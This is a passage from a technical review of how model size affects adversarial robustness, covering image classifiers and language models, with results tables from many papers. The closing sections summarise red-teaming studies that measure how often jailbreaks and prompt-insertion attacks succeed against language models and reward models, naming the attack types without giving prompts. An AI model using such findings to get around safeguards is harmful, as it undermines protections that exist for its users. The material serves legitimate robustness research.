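The two-unit network is fragile because each unit combines information from 500 examples. Starting from a positive example, an attacker can take a tiny step towards all the negative examples at once and away from all the positive ones. The movement relative to each example is small, but the effects on the two units add up. In the other network, the thresholds keep the units for distant examples switched off, so these small effects can't add up.

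A convex duality argument shows that, among networks without thresholds, two hidden units are enough to reach the largest normalised margin on this dataset. Every wider network with that margin represents the same function, so its boundary stays 1.0 away from the data and the extra width neither improves nor reduces robustness.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove a more general result in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They consider two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal points. Once gradient descent has separated the classes, the weights converge in direction to a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. In the settings they study, small L2 perturbations fool every such solution, although robust networks that fit the same data exist.

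The result depends on the geometry of the training points. In the example above, the shared units put the boundary at a distance of √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. With 10 examples instead of 1,000, the distance would be 10, not far from the thresholded network's 15.8. Photographs of similar objects are not at right angles to one another, so neither calculation gives a distance for CIFAR-10.

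### Exact fitting without label noise

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues prove this for linear regression with independent Gaussian features in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They allow only L2 perturbations that leave the true function's value unchanged, so a loss of robustness can't come from penalizing the model for correctly changing its prediction.

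With more features than examples, the training data don't determine all the coefficients. The exact fit with the smallest coefficients captures part of the true direction but also places some weight in other directions. This extra weight does limited harm on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can use it to change the prediction without changing the correct answer.

When there are twice as many features as examples and the true coefficients have norm 1, the exact fit has a standard risk of 0.50 and a risk of 0.77 under an attack of radius 0.4. Multiplying all its coefficients by 0.75 raises the standard risk to 0.53 but lowers the risk under attack to 0.73. The smaller coefficients no longer fit the training data exactly, but they leave less unnecessary weight for the attacker to use. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients in a similar way, and Donhauser and colleagues show that a well-chosen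 ridge penalty improves robustness even far beyond the interpolation threshold.

In an experiment on distinguishing the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, stopping training early made shallow neural networks slightly more robust than training to convergence. The networks had up to 10,000 hidden units, and the data excluded examples that might be noisy. On synthetic data, early stopping and ridge regularisation also made adversarially trained linear classifiers more robust.

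These results compare exact and inexact fits at the same model size, so a large model that fits exactly can still be more robust than a smaller one that does, even if stopping training earlier would make both more robust. The regression theorem depends on having too few examples to determine a direction that weights every feature equally. If a few strong features carried most of the signal, the same number of examples might determine their coefficients well.

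### Memorised label noise

In the two-squares example, fitting wrong labels exactly made a classifier vulnerable almost everywhere. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting* proves a more general result for data concentrated in a limited number of small balls, provided each ball contains only one true class. Points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, so if the ball contains a single mislabelled training example, an attack of radius 2ρ can move every other point in the ball to that example, where the classifier has memorised the wrong label.

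Suppose 100 such balls each contain 0.9% of the data, for a total of 90%, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. The probability that a random training example is mislabelled and lies in a particular ball is then 0.00009. With about 84,000 examples, there is a 95% probability that every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. If every ball does, any classifier that fits the training set has an error under attack of at least 90%, whatever its size or architecture. Its error on new, unmodified inputs can still be close to zero if it is wrong only at the memorised points.

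In experiments on MNIST and with three architectures on CIFAR-10, adding wrong labels increased the error under attack much faster than the error on unmodified images. In another MNIST test, 15% of the training images received random labels. A network with standard training fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had wrong labels.

The number of adversarial examples also depended on how long the network had trained. In a simplified task built from two digits, the network had learned the correct labels by step 20 but had not yet fitted the wrong ones. It had far fewer adversarial examples then than at step 160, when it had memorised the wrong labels too.

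Greater size can therefore reduce robustness by letting a network memorise wrong labels that a smaller one couldn't fit. Once a network fits all the labels, widening it further can't remove the vulnerability that the theorem guarantees. The law of robustness concerns how smoothly a model can fit noisy labels, but even the smoothest exact fit gives the wrong answer at a mislabelled point.

How much this matters for photographs depends on whether they form small enough clusters. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images with different original labels are too far apart for an attack with a radius of 0.031 to turn one into another, so the attack can't simply copy a memorised image with another label. A network may still extend a wrong label to the area around a memorised image, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must.

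## Larger models under adversarial training

Stopping training early made some of the shallow networks in the previous section more robust, and it matters more in deep networks trained against attacks. Under adversarial training, larger networks usually do better on both unmodified and attacked images, as early experiments by Kurakin, Mądry, Suggala and their colleagues suggested. But the benefit of size depends on when training stops and how strongly the loss penalises unstable predictions. Much of the later progress has also come from additional training images.

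### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the error under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. The error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after they first reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then rose to 51.4%, even as the network kept improving on attacked training images. They called this robust overfitting. In standard training, by contrast, test performance usually keeps improving or levels off.

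The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Data | L-infinity radius | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Keeping the best network from the middle of training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.2 points. Mądry and colleagues gained only 2.1 points by making their network ten times as wide. Their wide network had fitted its attacked training images almost completely, so robust overfitting may have hidden part of the benefit of width.

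Choosing when to stop training by looking at test images gives a slightly optimistic result. When Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 images held back from training, a ResNet-18 had an error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose it using the test set. Stopping early also removed the apparent advantage of several newer training methods over plain PGD training. Weight decay and common forms of data augmentation reduced robust overfitting, but none of them alone worked better than stopping early.

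### Why double descent does not contradict it

Rice and colleagues trained wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10. As the networks widened, the error under attack at the end of training followed a double-descent curve, while the lowest error reached during training kept falling. At every width, the final error was clearly higher than the lowest.

This looks like a contradiction because longer training and greater width both make the training data easier to fit, and both raise Nakkiran and colleagues' measure of effective complexity. If only this complexity mattered, training a large network for longer should eventually help in the same way as widening it.

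However, one curve shows the final errors of different networks, while the other shows a single network's error over the course of training. Suppose three networks of increasing width reach lowest errors of 52%, 48% and 45%, and further training adds 1, 8 and 6 points, giving final errors of 53%, 56% and 51%. The final error rises and then falls with width, even though the lowest error falls throughout and longer training harms all three networks.

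A narrow network may lose little because it cannot fit the attacked training images closely. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the ordinary double descent peak to networks near the interpolation threshold having few ways to fit the data, and that explanation could apply here too. Rice and colleagues conclude only that double descent and robust overfitting are separate effects.

The double-descent shape also depends on the network's activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when the input becomes positive. SiLU replaces the jump with a smooth curve by multiplying the input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, compared activations by their curvature, the largest value of the second derivative. LiSHT, another smooth activation, has much higher curvature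 than SiLU. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was:

| Activation | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

The ReLU network lost 1.8 points when trained to the end, while the SiLU network lost only 0.5. Singla and colleagues then varied the width of a 28-layer wide ResNet. With ReLU, they reproduced the double-descent curve, but with SiLU the error under attack fell steadily as width increased. A SiLU network of width 4 matched a ReLU network of width 15, which has roughly 14 times as many weights. At large widths, the ReLU networks caught up, so the smoother activation mainly helped smaller networks.

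Underfitting may explain this. The SiLU ResNet-18 classified only 56% of the attacked training images correctly. If the SiLU networks in the width experiment also underfitted, the interpolation threshold may have moved to larger widths, possibly beyond the range tested. SiLU would then act as a regulariser, as Singla and colleagues suggest.

A narrower gap between training and test accuracy does not by itself make a network more robust. In another experiment, Singla and colleagues used the activation x/(1 + e^(−βx)), whose curvature grows with β. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 widened the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but it raised robust accuracy on test images from 45.2% to 50.6%. Low curvature had reduced overfitting largely by keeping the network from fitting the training images well.

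### Accuracy and stability in wider networks

The networks that gain robust accuracy with width also gain clean accuracy, and the two gains are easy to confuse. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates them by counting stable predictions. A prediction is stable if no perturbation within the radius changes it, whether or not it is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable.

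They trained 34-layer wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its loss has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

loss = cross-entropy on the clean image + λ · (largest change in the predicted probabilities within the radius)

TRADES measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. The original TRADES experiments used λ = 6 for wide networks after tuning it on small ones.

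The table gives averages over three training runs under a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255. The first three rows use λ = 6, and the others use the λ that gave each width its highest robust accuracy. The last column is stability minus robust accuracy.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stable predictions | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 21.5% |
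| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 13.1% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 15.6% |

At λ = 6, increasing the width from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered stability by 2.1 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. But the fall in stability came entirely from a large drop in predictions that were stable but wrong. The share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack rose slightly, from 62.7% to 63.8%.

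Their conclusion fits ordinary adversarial training better. With the loss that Mądry and colleagues used, the same increase in width lowered stability from 66.5% to 61.6% and the share of correct predictions that survived attack from 62.1% to 58.5%. Robust accuracy still rose by 2.1 points because clean accuracy rose by 8.3 points.

In both methods, the best weight on stability grew with width. For ordinary adversarial training, it was 1.25 at width 1 and 2 at width 10, the largest value tested. With these weights, the tenfold increase in width added 6.5 points of robust accuracy instead of 2.1. Researchers who use one weight for every size can therefore underestimate the benefit of larger networks.

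With TRADES, all three widths had almost the same stability, about 72%, at the best weights. At those weights, the widest network had 8.4 points more clean accuracy and 8.4 points more robust accuracy than the narrowest. If 65.1% of its correct predictions had survived the attack, as in the narrowest network, the extra clean accuracy would have added about 5.5 points of robust accuracy. The other 2.9 points came from a higher survival rate. Most of the improvement appeared by width 5, and doubling the width added only 0.8 points.

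Wu and colleagues attribute the lower stability of wide networks to steeper functions. They estimated the local Lipschitz constant of the loss around each image from the steepest slope found during ten attack steps. Wider networks generally had larger values throughout training.

They also derived an upper limit on the slope for very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. For m units per layer and H layers, the limit is of order √(mH), so it grows with width. This does not show that the slope itself must grow, and the theory covers networks whose first and last layers never change.

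The measured slopes show the opposite trend to that found by Gamba and colleagues, in which sensitivity fell with width beyond the interpolation threshold after standard training. This may be because a small network can lower its adversarial training loss by giving similar outputs for many inputs, as the smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues did. A wider network can separate the classes better, but its outputs must then change more from one class to another.

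Testing six values of λ on a wide network is expensive, so Wu and colleagues proposed width adjusted regularisation. They first tune λ on a thin network and record the ratio ζ between its clean loss and its stability loss at the end of training. While training a wider network, they update λ at every step:

new λ = max( λ + 0.1 · (ζ − clean loss / stability loss), 0 )

If the stability loss becomes too large compared with the clean loss, the ratio falls below ζ and λ rises. For the width-10 network, the procedure arrived at λ = 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.5%. This matched manual tuning but took about 50 GPU hours instead of 192. Under AutoAttack, the network reached 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same size, so the improvement was not specific to PGD.

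In Hassani and Javanmard's random-features model, extra width eventually increased the risk under stronger attacks. Adjusting λ was enough to keep robust accuracy rising over the widths that Wu and colleagues tested.

### Adversarial examples as a way to improve clean accuracy

Suggala and colleagues predicted that the clean error of adversarially trained networks would fall as capacity grows. Large networks could then approach the accuracy of standard training, but would not necessarily exceed it. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) exceeded it on ImageNet, using adversarial examples only to improve clean accuracy.

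They suspected that the usual loss of accuracy comes from mixing two kinds of image. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, so a single set of statistics describes neither well. Their method, AdvProp, keeps a separate set for each:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the normalisation layers reserved for attacked images.
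2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main normalisation layers.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked batch with the auxiliary ones.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

All other layers learn from both kinds of image. After training, Xie and colleagues discard the auxiliary layers and run the network with the main ones.

EfficientNets are a family of convolutional networks numbered from B0 to B7 in order of size. AdvProp improved their clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points in networks smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 in those larger than B4. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 81.9% in B3, removing about 1% of the errors, and from 84.5% to 85.2% in B7, removing about 4.5%. A still larger network, B8, with 88 million parameters, improved from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best result at the time without extra data.

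Part of this pattern could reflect the choice of attack strength, since Xie and colleagues tried several for each network and reported the best result. The smallest network did best with a radius of 1/255 and the largest with 4/255. But the gain also grew with size, from 0.3 points for B0 to 0.9 for B7, when they used 4/255 for every network and only basic data augmentation.

Larger networks also depended less on the separate normalisation layers. When Xie and colleagues ran the trained networks on clean images with the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in B0 and 1.9 in B7. Training B7 on a mix of clean and attacked images without separate layers raised its accuracy to 85.1%, 0.1 points below AdvProp.

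The same mixture, however, lowered the accuracy of ResNets of every size, by 3.2 points at 50 layers and 1.4 at 200, so architecture matters as well as size. With separate normalisation, the ResNets gained 0.4 points at 50 layers and 0.8 at 200. The mixture is much milder than training only on attacked images, which reduced the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%.

These results concern clean accuracy and performance on blurred, stylised or otherwise difficult images, so they don't show that AdvProp makes large networks robust to attacks. AdvProp also requires more computation than standard training. With a five-step attack, each batch takes five gradient computations to create the attacked images and two to train on the clean and attacked versions, compared with one in standard training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that AdvProp lost much of its accuracy when its training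 computation was cut to that of standard training.

### Scaling size and data together

Later work on robust accuracy has relied heavily on synthetic images. Researchers train a diffusion model on the original training set, then use it to generate millions of new images by gradually removing noise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how the benefits of network size, data quantity and image quality combine on CIFAR-10.

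They trained eight wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of their image generators and varied in quality. With few exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once, so there was little opportunity for the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found on repeated data.

For a network with N parameters and D training images, one of their fitted formulas for the loss is

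L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second, B/D^β, shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Enlarging the network without adding data therefore cannot lower the loss below B/D^β + E. B and E depend on image quality, and poor images raise E.

The computing cost of training is roughly proportional to N·D. For a fixed cost, the best choice satisfies

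α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At the best split of a computing budget between network size and data, a small percentage increase in network size lowers the loss as much as the same percentage increase in data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to their results and found that, as the budget increased, the best network size and dataset size grew at nearly the same rate.

The best balance between network size and number of images depends on image quality. By a simpler method that uses only the best results at each level of compute, a hundredfold increase in compute would call for a network about 13 times as large and 7 times as many images, if the images are good. With the poorest generator, it would call for a network about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, because additional poor images help little.

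Bartoldson and colleagues used these estimates to check the leading CIFAR-10 network of the time, which had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack. Their formulas indicated that it was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.6%. They also estimated that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, which implies training on about 2.2 times as many images.

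Their largest final network, WideResNet-94-16, reached a clean accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%. It has 94 layers and a width of 16, or roughly 365 million parameters if the count keeps growing with depth as it did in their other networks. It gained 2.1 points over the network with 79 million parameters, but it was both larger and trained more, so the effects of size and training can't be separated by comparing the two runs.

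Their study may slightly underestimate the value of size. They trained every network with TRADES and a stability weight of 5, but Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a larger weight. A scaling study that adjusted the weight for each size could find a different balance between parameters and images.

### How much comes from size and how much from data

Comparisons that change only one factor, or nearly so, give a clearer picture of their separate effects:

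| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | What changed | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, tuned TRADES | width from 1 to 10 | 8.4 points, PGD |
| Wu and colleagues, with extra images | width from 10 to 20 | 1.8 points, AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues, width 10 | extra images; depth from 34 to 28 | 5.3 points, AutoAttack |
| Rice and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 500,000 extra images | 6.5 points, PGD |
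| Bartoldson and colleagues | smaller network, more images, equal cost | 0.9 points, AutoAttack |

The extra images in the second, third and fourth rows are real photographs labeled by a classifier. They raised robust accuracy by several points without a larger network. The third row probably understates their effect slightly, because the network trained with extra images was also shallower.

Increasing size helped most when the starting network was very narrow. A tenfold increase in width multiplies the number of weights by about 100, so the first row covers a far greater change in size than the second. Data and size each limit how much the other can help, so the gains in the table can't be split into fixed shares for each. In the second row, for example, doubling the width might have helped less without the extra images.

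Better use of the same generators can also improve a network of fixed size. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers on up to 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and added a loss term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the diffusion model. Both clean and robust accuracy improved on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, without larger classifiers.

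*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that larger models generally have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The models in such comparisons often also differ in architecture and training, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size as well as the width experiments do.

### A ceiling below 100%

The formulas of Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network.

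To find a cause, they examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team labelled these images and got about 64% right on average, roughly 25 percentage points less than on the unmodified versions. If people could recognise every attacked image that the network classified correctly, human accuracy on all the attacked images would be about 90.5%. The study is small, and that assumption is untested.

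Bartoldson and colleagues used answers from the three people and the language model GPT-4 to judge that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others seemed to show an object from a different class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

This supports Suggala and colleagues' objection to counting perturbations that change what an image shows. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes lie far more than 16/255 apart, but a perturbed photograph can look like another class without coming close to any photograph in the dataset. A network scores better on the benchmark if it gives such an image its original label, even though people would disagree with that label.

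### The best results and the remaining accuracy gap

RobustBench, a public catalogue of defended models, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 of these models with that of networks from standard training. RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024, so its leading results are still from that year, although work outside the catalogue may have surpassed them.

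| Data | Radius | Leading network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, a vision transformer | about 200 million | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Both networks use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. On CIFAR-10, the leading network has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, but its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher with no increase in size.

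The remaining gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks depends on which standard network is used for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the best standard network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, 5.9 points above the leading robust one. A WideResNet-28-10, a much smaller network from the same family as the robust one, reaches 96.0% with standard training, 2.4 points above it. On ImageNet, the leading robust network is 12.2 points below the best standard network and 3.8 points below the median one.

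Comparing models with the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. The average gap is 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match and 8.5 points for the 30 ImageNet models. These averages include old and weak models as well as the best ones. For some ImageNet architectures, Bunzel used accuracies from an older training recipe instead of the improved one, which makes the gap look smaller.

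On ImageNet, the gap between the average clean accuracy of the robust models and the best standard accuracy fell from about 25 points in 2019 to 14 in 2024. The robust models' average rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best standard accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. Architectures and training methods also changed over those years, so the narrowing can't be credited to size alone.

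## Comparisons across released vision and language models

Researchers can study a much wider range of sizes by testing models that others have released. But a larger released model usually differs from a smaller one in architecture, training data and training recipe too. Suppose attacks fool an old model with 10 million parameters on 60% of images and a newer one with 100 million on 40%. If the newer recipe alone would have brought the small model down to 45%, size accounts for only 5 of the 20 points. Researchers can't tell this from the comparison, because nobody trained the small model with the newer recipe.

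The width experiments avoided this problem by holding the training recipe fixed. Comparisons of released models instead test whether size predicts robustness among models that people use, despite their other differences.

### Eighteen ImageNet models

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet models from 2012 to 2017, with 0.5 million to 144 million parameters. The strongest attacks fooled nearly every model on almost every image, so the paper measured how large a perturbation each attack needed. Most of these attacks had to make the model choose a particular wrong class, which usually takes a larger change than causing any error at all.

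Among the models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the more accurate ones were easier to fool. With the error rate e written as a fraction, the fitted line for L-infinity attacks is

average perturbation = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(e)

For AlexNet, the oldest model, the classification error e is 0.431 and the line gives 0.038. For NASNet, the most accurate, e is 0.173 and the line gives 0.011. NASNet was therefore much less robust than AlexNet, although it is larger, with 89 million parameters compared with 60 million.

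Su and colleagues tested each model only on images it classified correctly. The more accurate models were therefore tested on harder images too, which could have made them look less robust. But the trend remained when the test was repeated on 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly. The L2 results do make models with larger inputs look less robust, because Su and colleagues divided the L2 norm by the number of pixels, while the norm of a uniform change grows only with the square root of that number. The same per-pixel change to an image with four times as many pixels therefore gets half the score. The L-infinity results don't have this problem.

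Su and colleagues found that models from the same family had similar robustness, and concluded that architecture matters more than size. They illustrate this by contrasting AlexNet with a small MobileNet that had almost the same accuracy but was easier to fool. However, the MobileNet had only about 1.4 million parameters, so its size could explain the difference just as well as its architecture. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper models were slightly more robust to L-infinity attacks.

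### Effective dimensionality

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, looked for a better predictor of robustness than parameter count. They used effective dimensionality, which estimates how many directions in the space of parameters the data determine. If λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along direction i and z is a positive constant, it is

N = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if its curvature is high and almost nothing if it is nearly flat. With z = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1, the three directions add 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, for an effective dimensionality of about 2. A model with more parameters can have a lower effective dimensionality if the loss is flat in most directions.

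Tests of several families of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, at L-infinity radii from 1/255 to 8/255. Larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones in the same family, though the gain was sometimes marginal and some families didn't show it. Size was a poor predictor of robustness across families.

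Effective dimensionality usually fell as models grew, and models with lower values were generally more robust. The main exceptions were the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on CIFAR, which showed no clear trend with size. Gamba and colleagues derived a link between sensitivity to the weights and sensitivity to the input, which makes the relation between effective dimensionality and robustness plausible. But Khachaturov and Mullins caution that the correlation they found does not establish causation, and that they could not test larger models.

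Their AutoAttack results are also hard to interpret. They counted an image as correct if its true class remained among the model's five highest-scoring classes, although AutoAttack is designed only to change the top prediction. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, random guessing would be counted as correct half the time. They scored their PGD results on the top prediction, and these show a similar but less consistent pattern.

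### A fit across 36 vision models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers larger and more recent models. Its 36 vision models have 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after a change. The study averages this rate over six kinds of test:

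- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the image
- other patterns of polygons laid over the image
- objects cut out and placed on a black or patterned background
- image corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object

The fitted relation with size is

ASR = −13.39 · log₁₀(parameters) + 141.18

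This gives a rate of about 42% for a model with 25 million parameters and about 29% for one with 250 million, so a tenfold increase in size is associated with a rate about 13 points lower.

Larger models in the study were usually trained on more images, with a correlation of 0.59. In a second fit that includes both quantities, ten times as many parameters lower the rate by 12.5 points, and ten times as many images lower it by only 0.5. The fit does not account for image quality, architecture or training method.

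Models of equal size show how much these other factors can matter. Four versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, have about 428 million parameters each but were trained on different datasets. Their average rates were 27.1%, 24.3%, 24.0% and 18.5%. The worst and best differ by 8.6 points, and according to the fit, a model would have to be more than four times as large to improve by that much. The four DINOv2 models allow a better comparison of sizes because they were all trained on the same 142 million images. The larger ones were more robust, and the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the study, 10.3%.

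The fit does not measure worst-case robustness within a small radius, because none of the tests searches for the perturbation that most harms a particular model's performance. The gap between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations is also wider than on CIFAR-10. If the score changes linearly with the input, a worst-case perturbation changes it about 388 times as much as a random one of the same size in 224-by-224 colour images, compared with about 55 times on CIFAR-10.

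The tests also do not limit the size of a change. Covering part of a photograph with polygons moves it far outside a radius such as 8/255, so a model could be stable everywhere within that radius and still fail the test. The study leaves for future work the question of whether the same trends hold under gradient-based attacks.

### Language models without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of language models. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion into classifiers, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Howe and colleagues trained them on up to six classification tasks:

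- recognising spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

The attacks added a short piece of text to the prompt. As in the vision study, the success rate counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack.

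Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, the median attack success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to less than 20% against the largest. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in comparing word lengths. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

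Clean accuracy can't explain much of the spam result, because it was at least 98% at every size. The Pythia models also share one architecture and one training set of about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing most released models does. In the Qwen2.5 family, by contrast, Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion.

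The clearest trend was in a test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, where robustness rose steadily from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from it. Without an attack, the smallest model refused only about 56% of the requests, compared with 98% for the largest. The attack success rate counts only requests that a model first refused, so it leaves out many that the smallest model answered without an attack.

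### Language models with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, each time attacking 200 more examples and training on 1,000 drawn from the attacked and unmodified ones. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Accuracy on unmodified text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training of image models usually lowers their accuracy on unmodified images.

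Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more total computation because each example takes more computation to process. Part of their advantage was there from the start. Models of different sizes improved at similar rates, so when a larger model started out more robust, the gap stayed about the same.

Size had a clearer effect when the test attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that added text at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the text inserted 90% of the way through. On the spam task, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, no model size was reliably robust.

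The attacker had the advantage at every size. If the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than twice its previous computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest it could eventually reverse if the trend continues.

### Later results on language models

Several studies from 2026 found that the benefit of size depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen2.5 chat models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded within ten attempts.

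| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's gradients | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Another language model rewrites the prompt | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase is because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so running it takes more computation.

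Training affected robustness more than size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, each from a different stage of training. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 100% of requests before the model was trained to follow instructions, 31% after the first stage of that training, and 52% and 54% after the next two.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven language models from different families. Attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models (rank correlation −0.64), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 18.4% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a difference that size can hardly explain.

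*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests three reward models, which score the quality of a language model's replies. They have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as size increased. To the researchers' knowledge, none of the three had received adversarial training.

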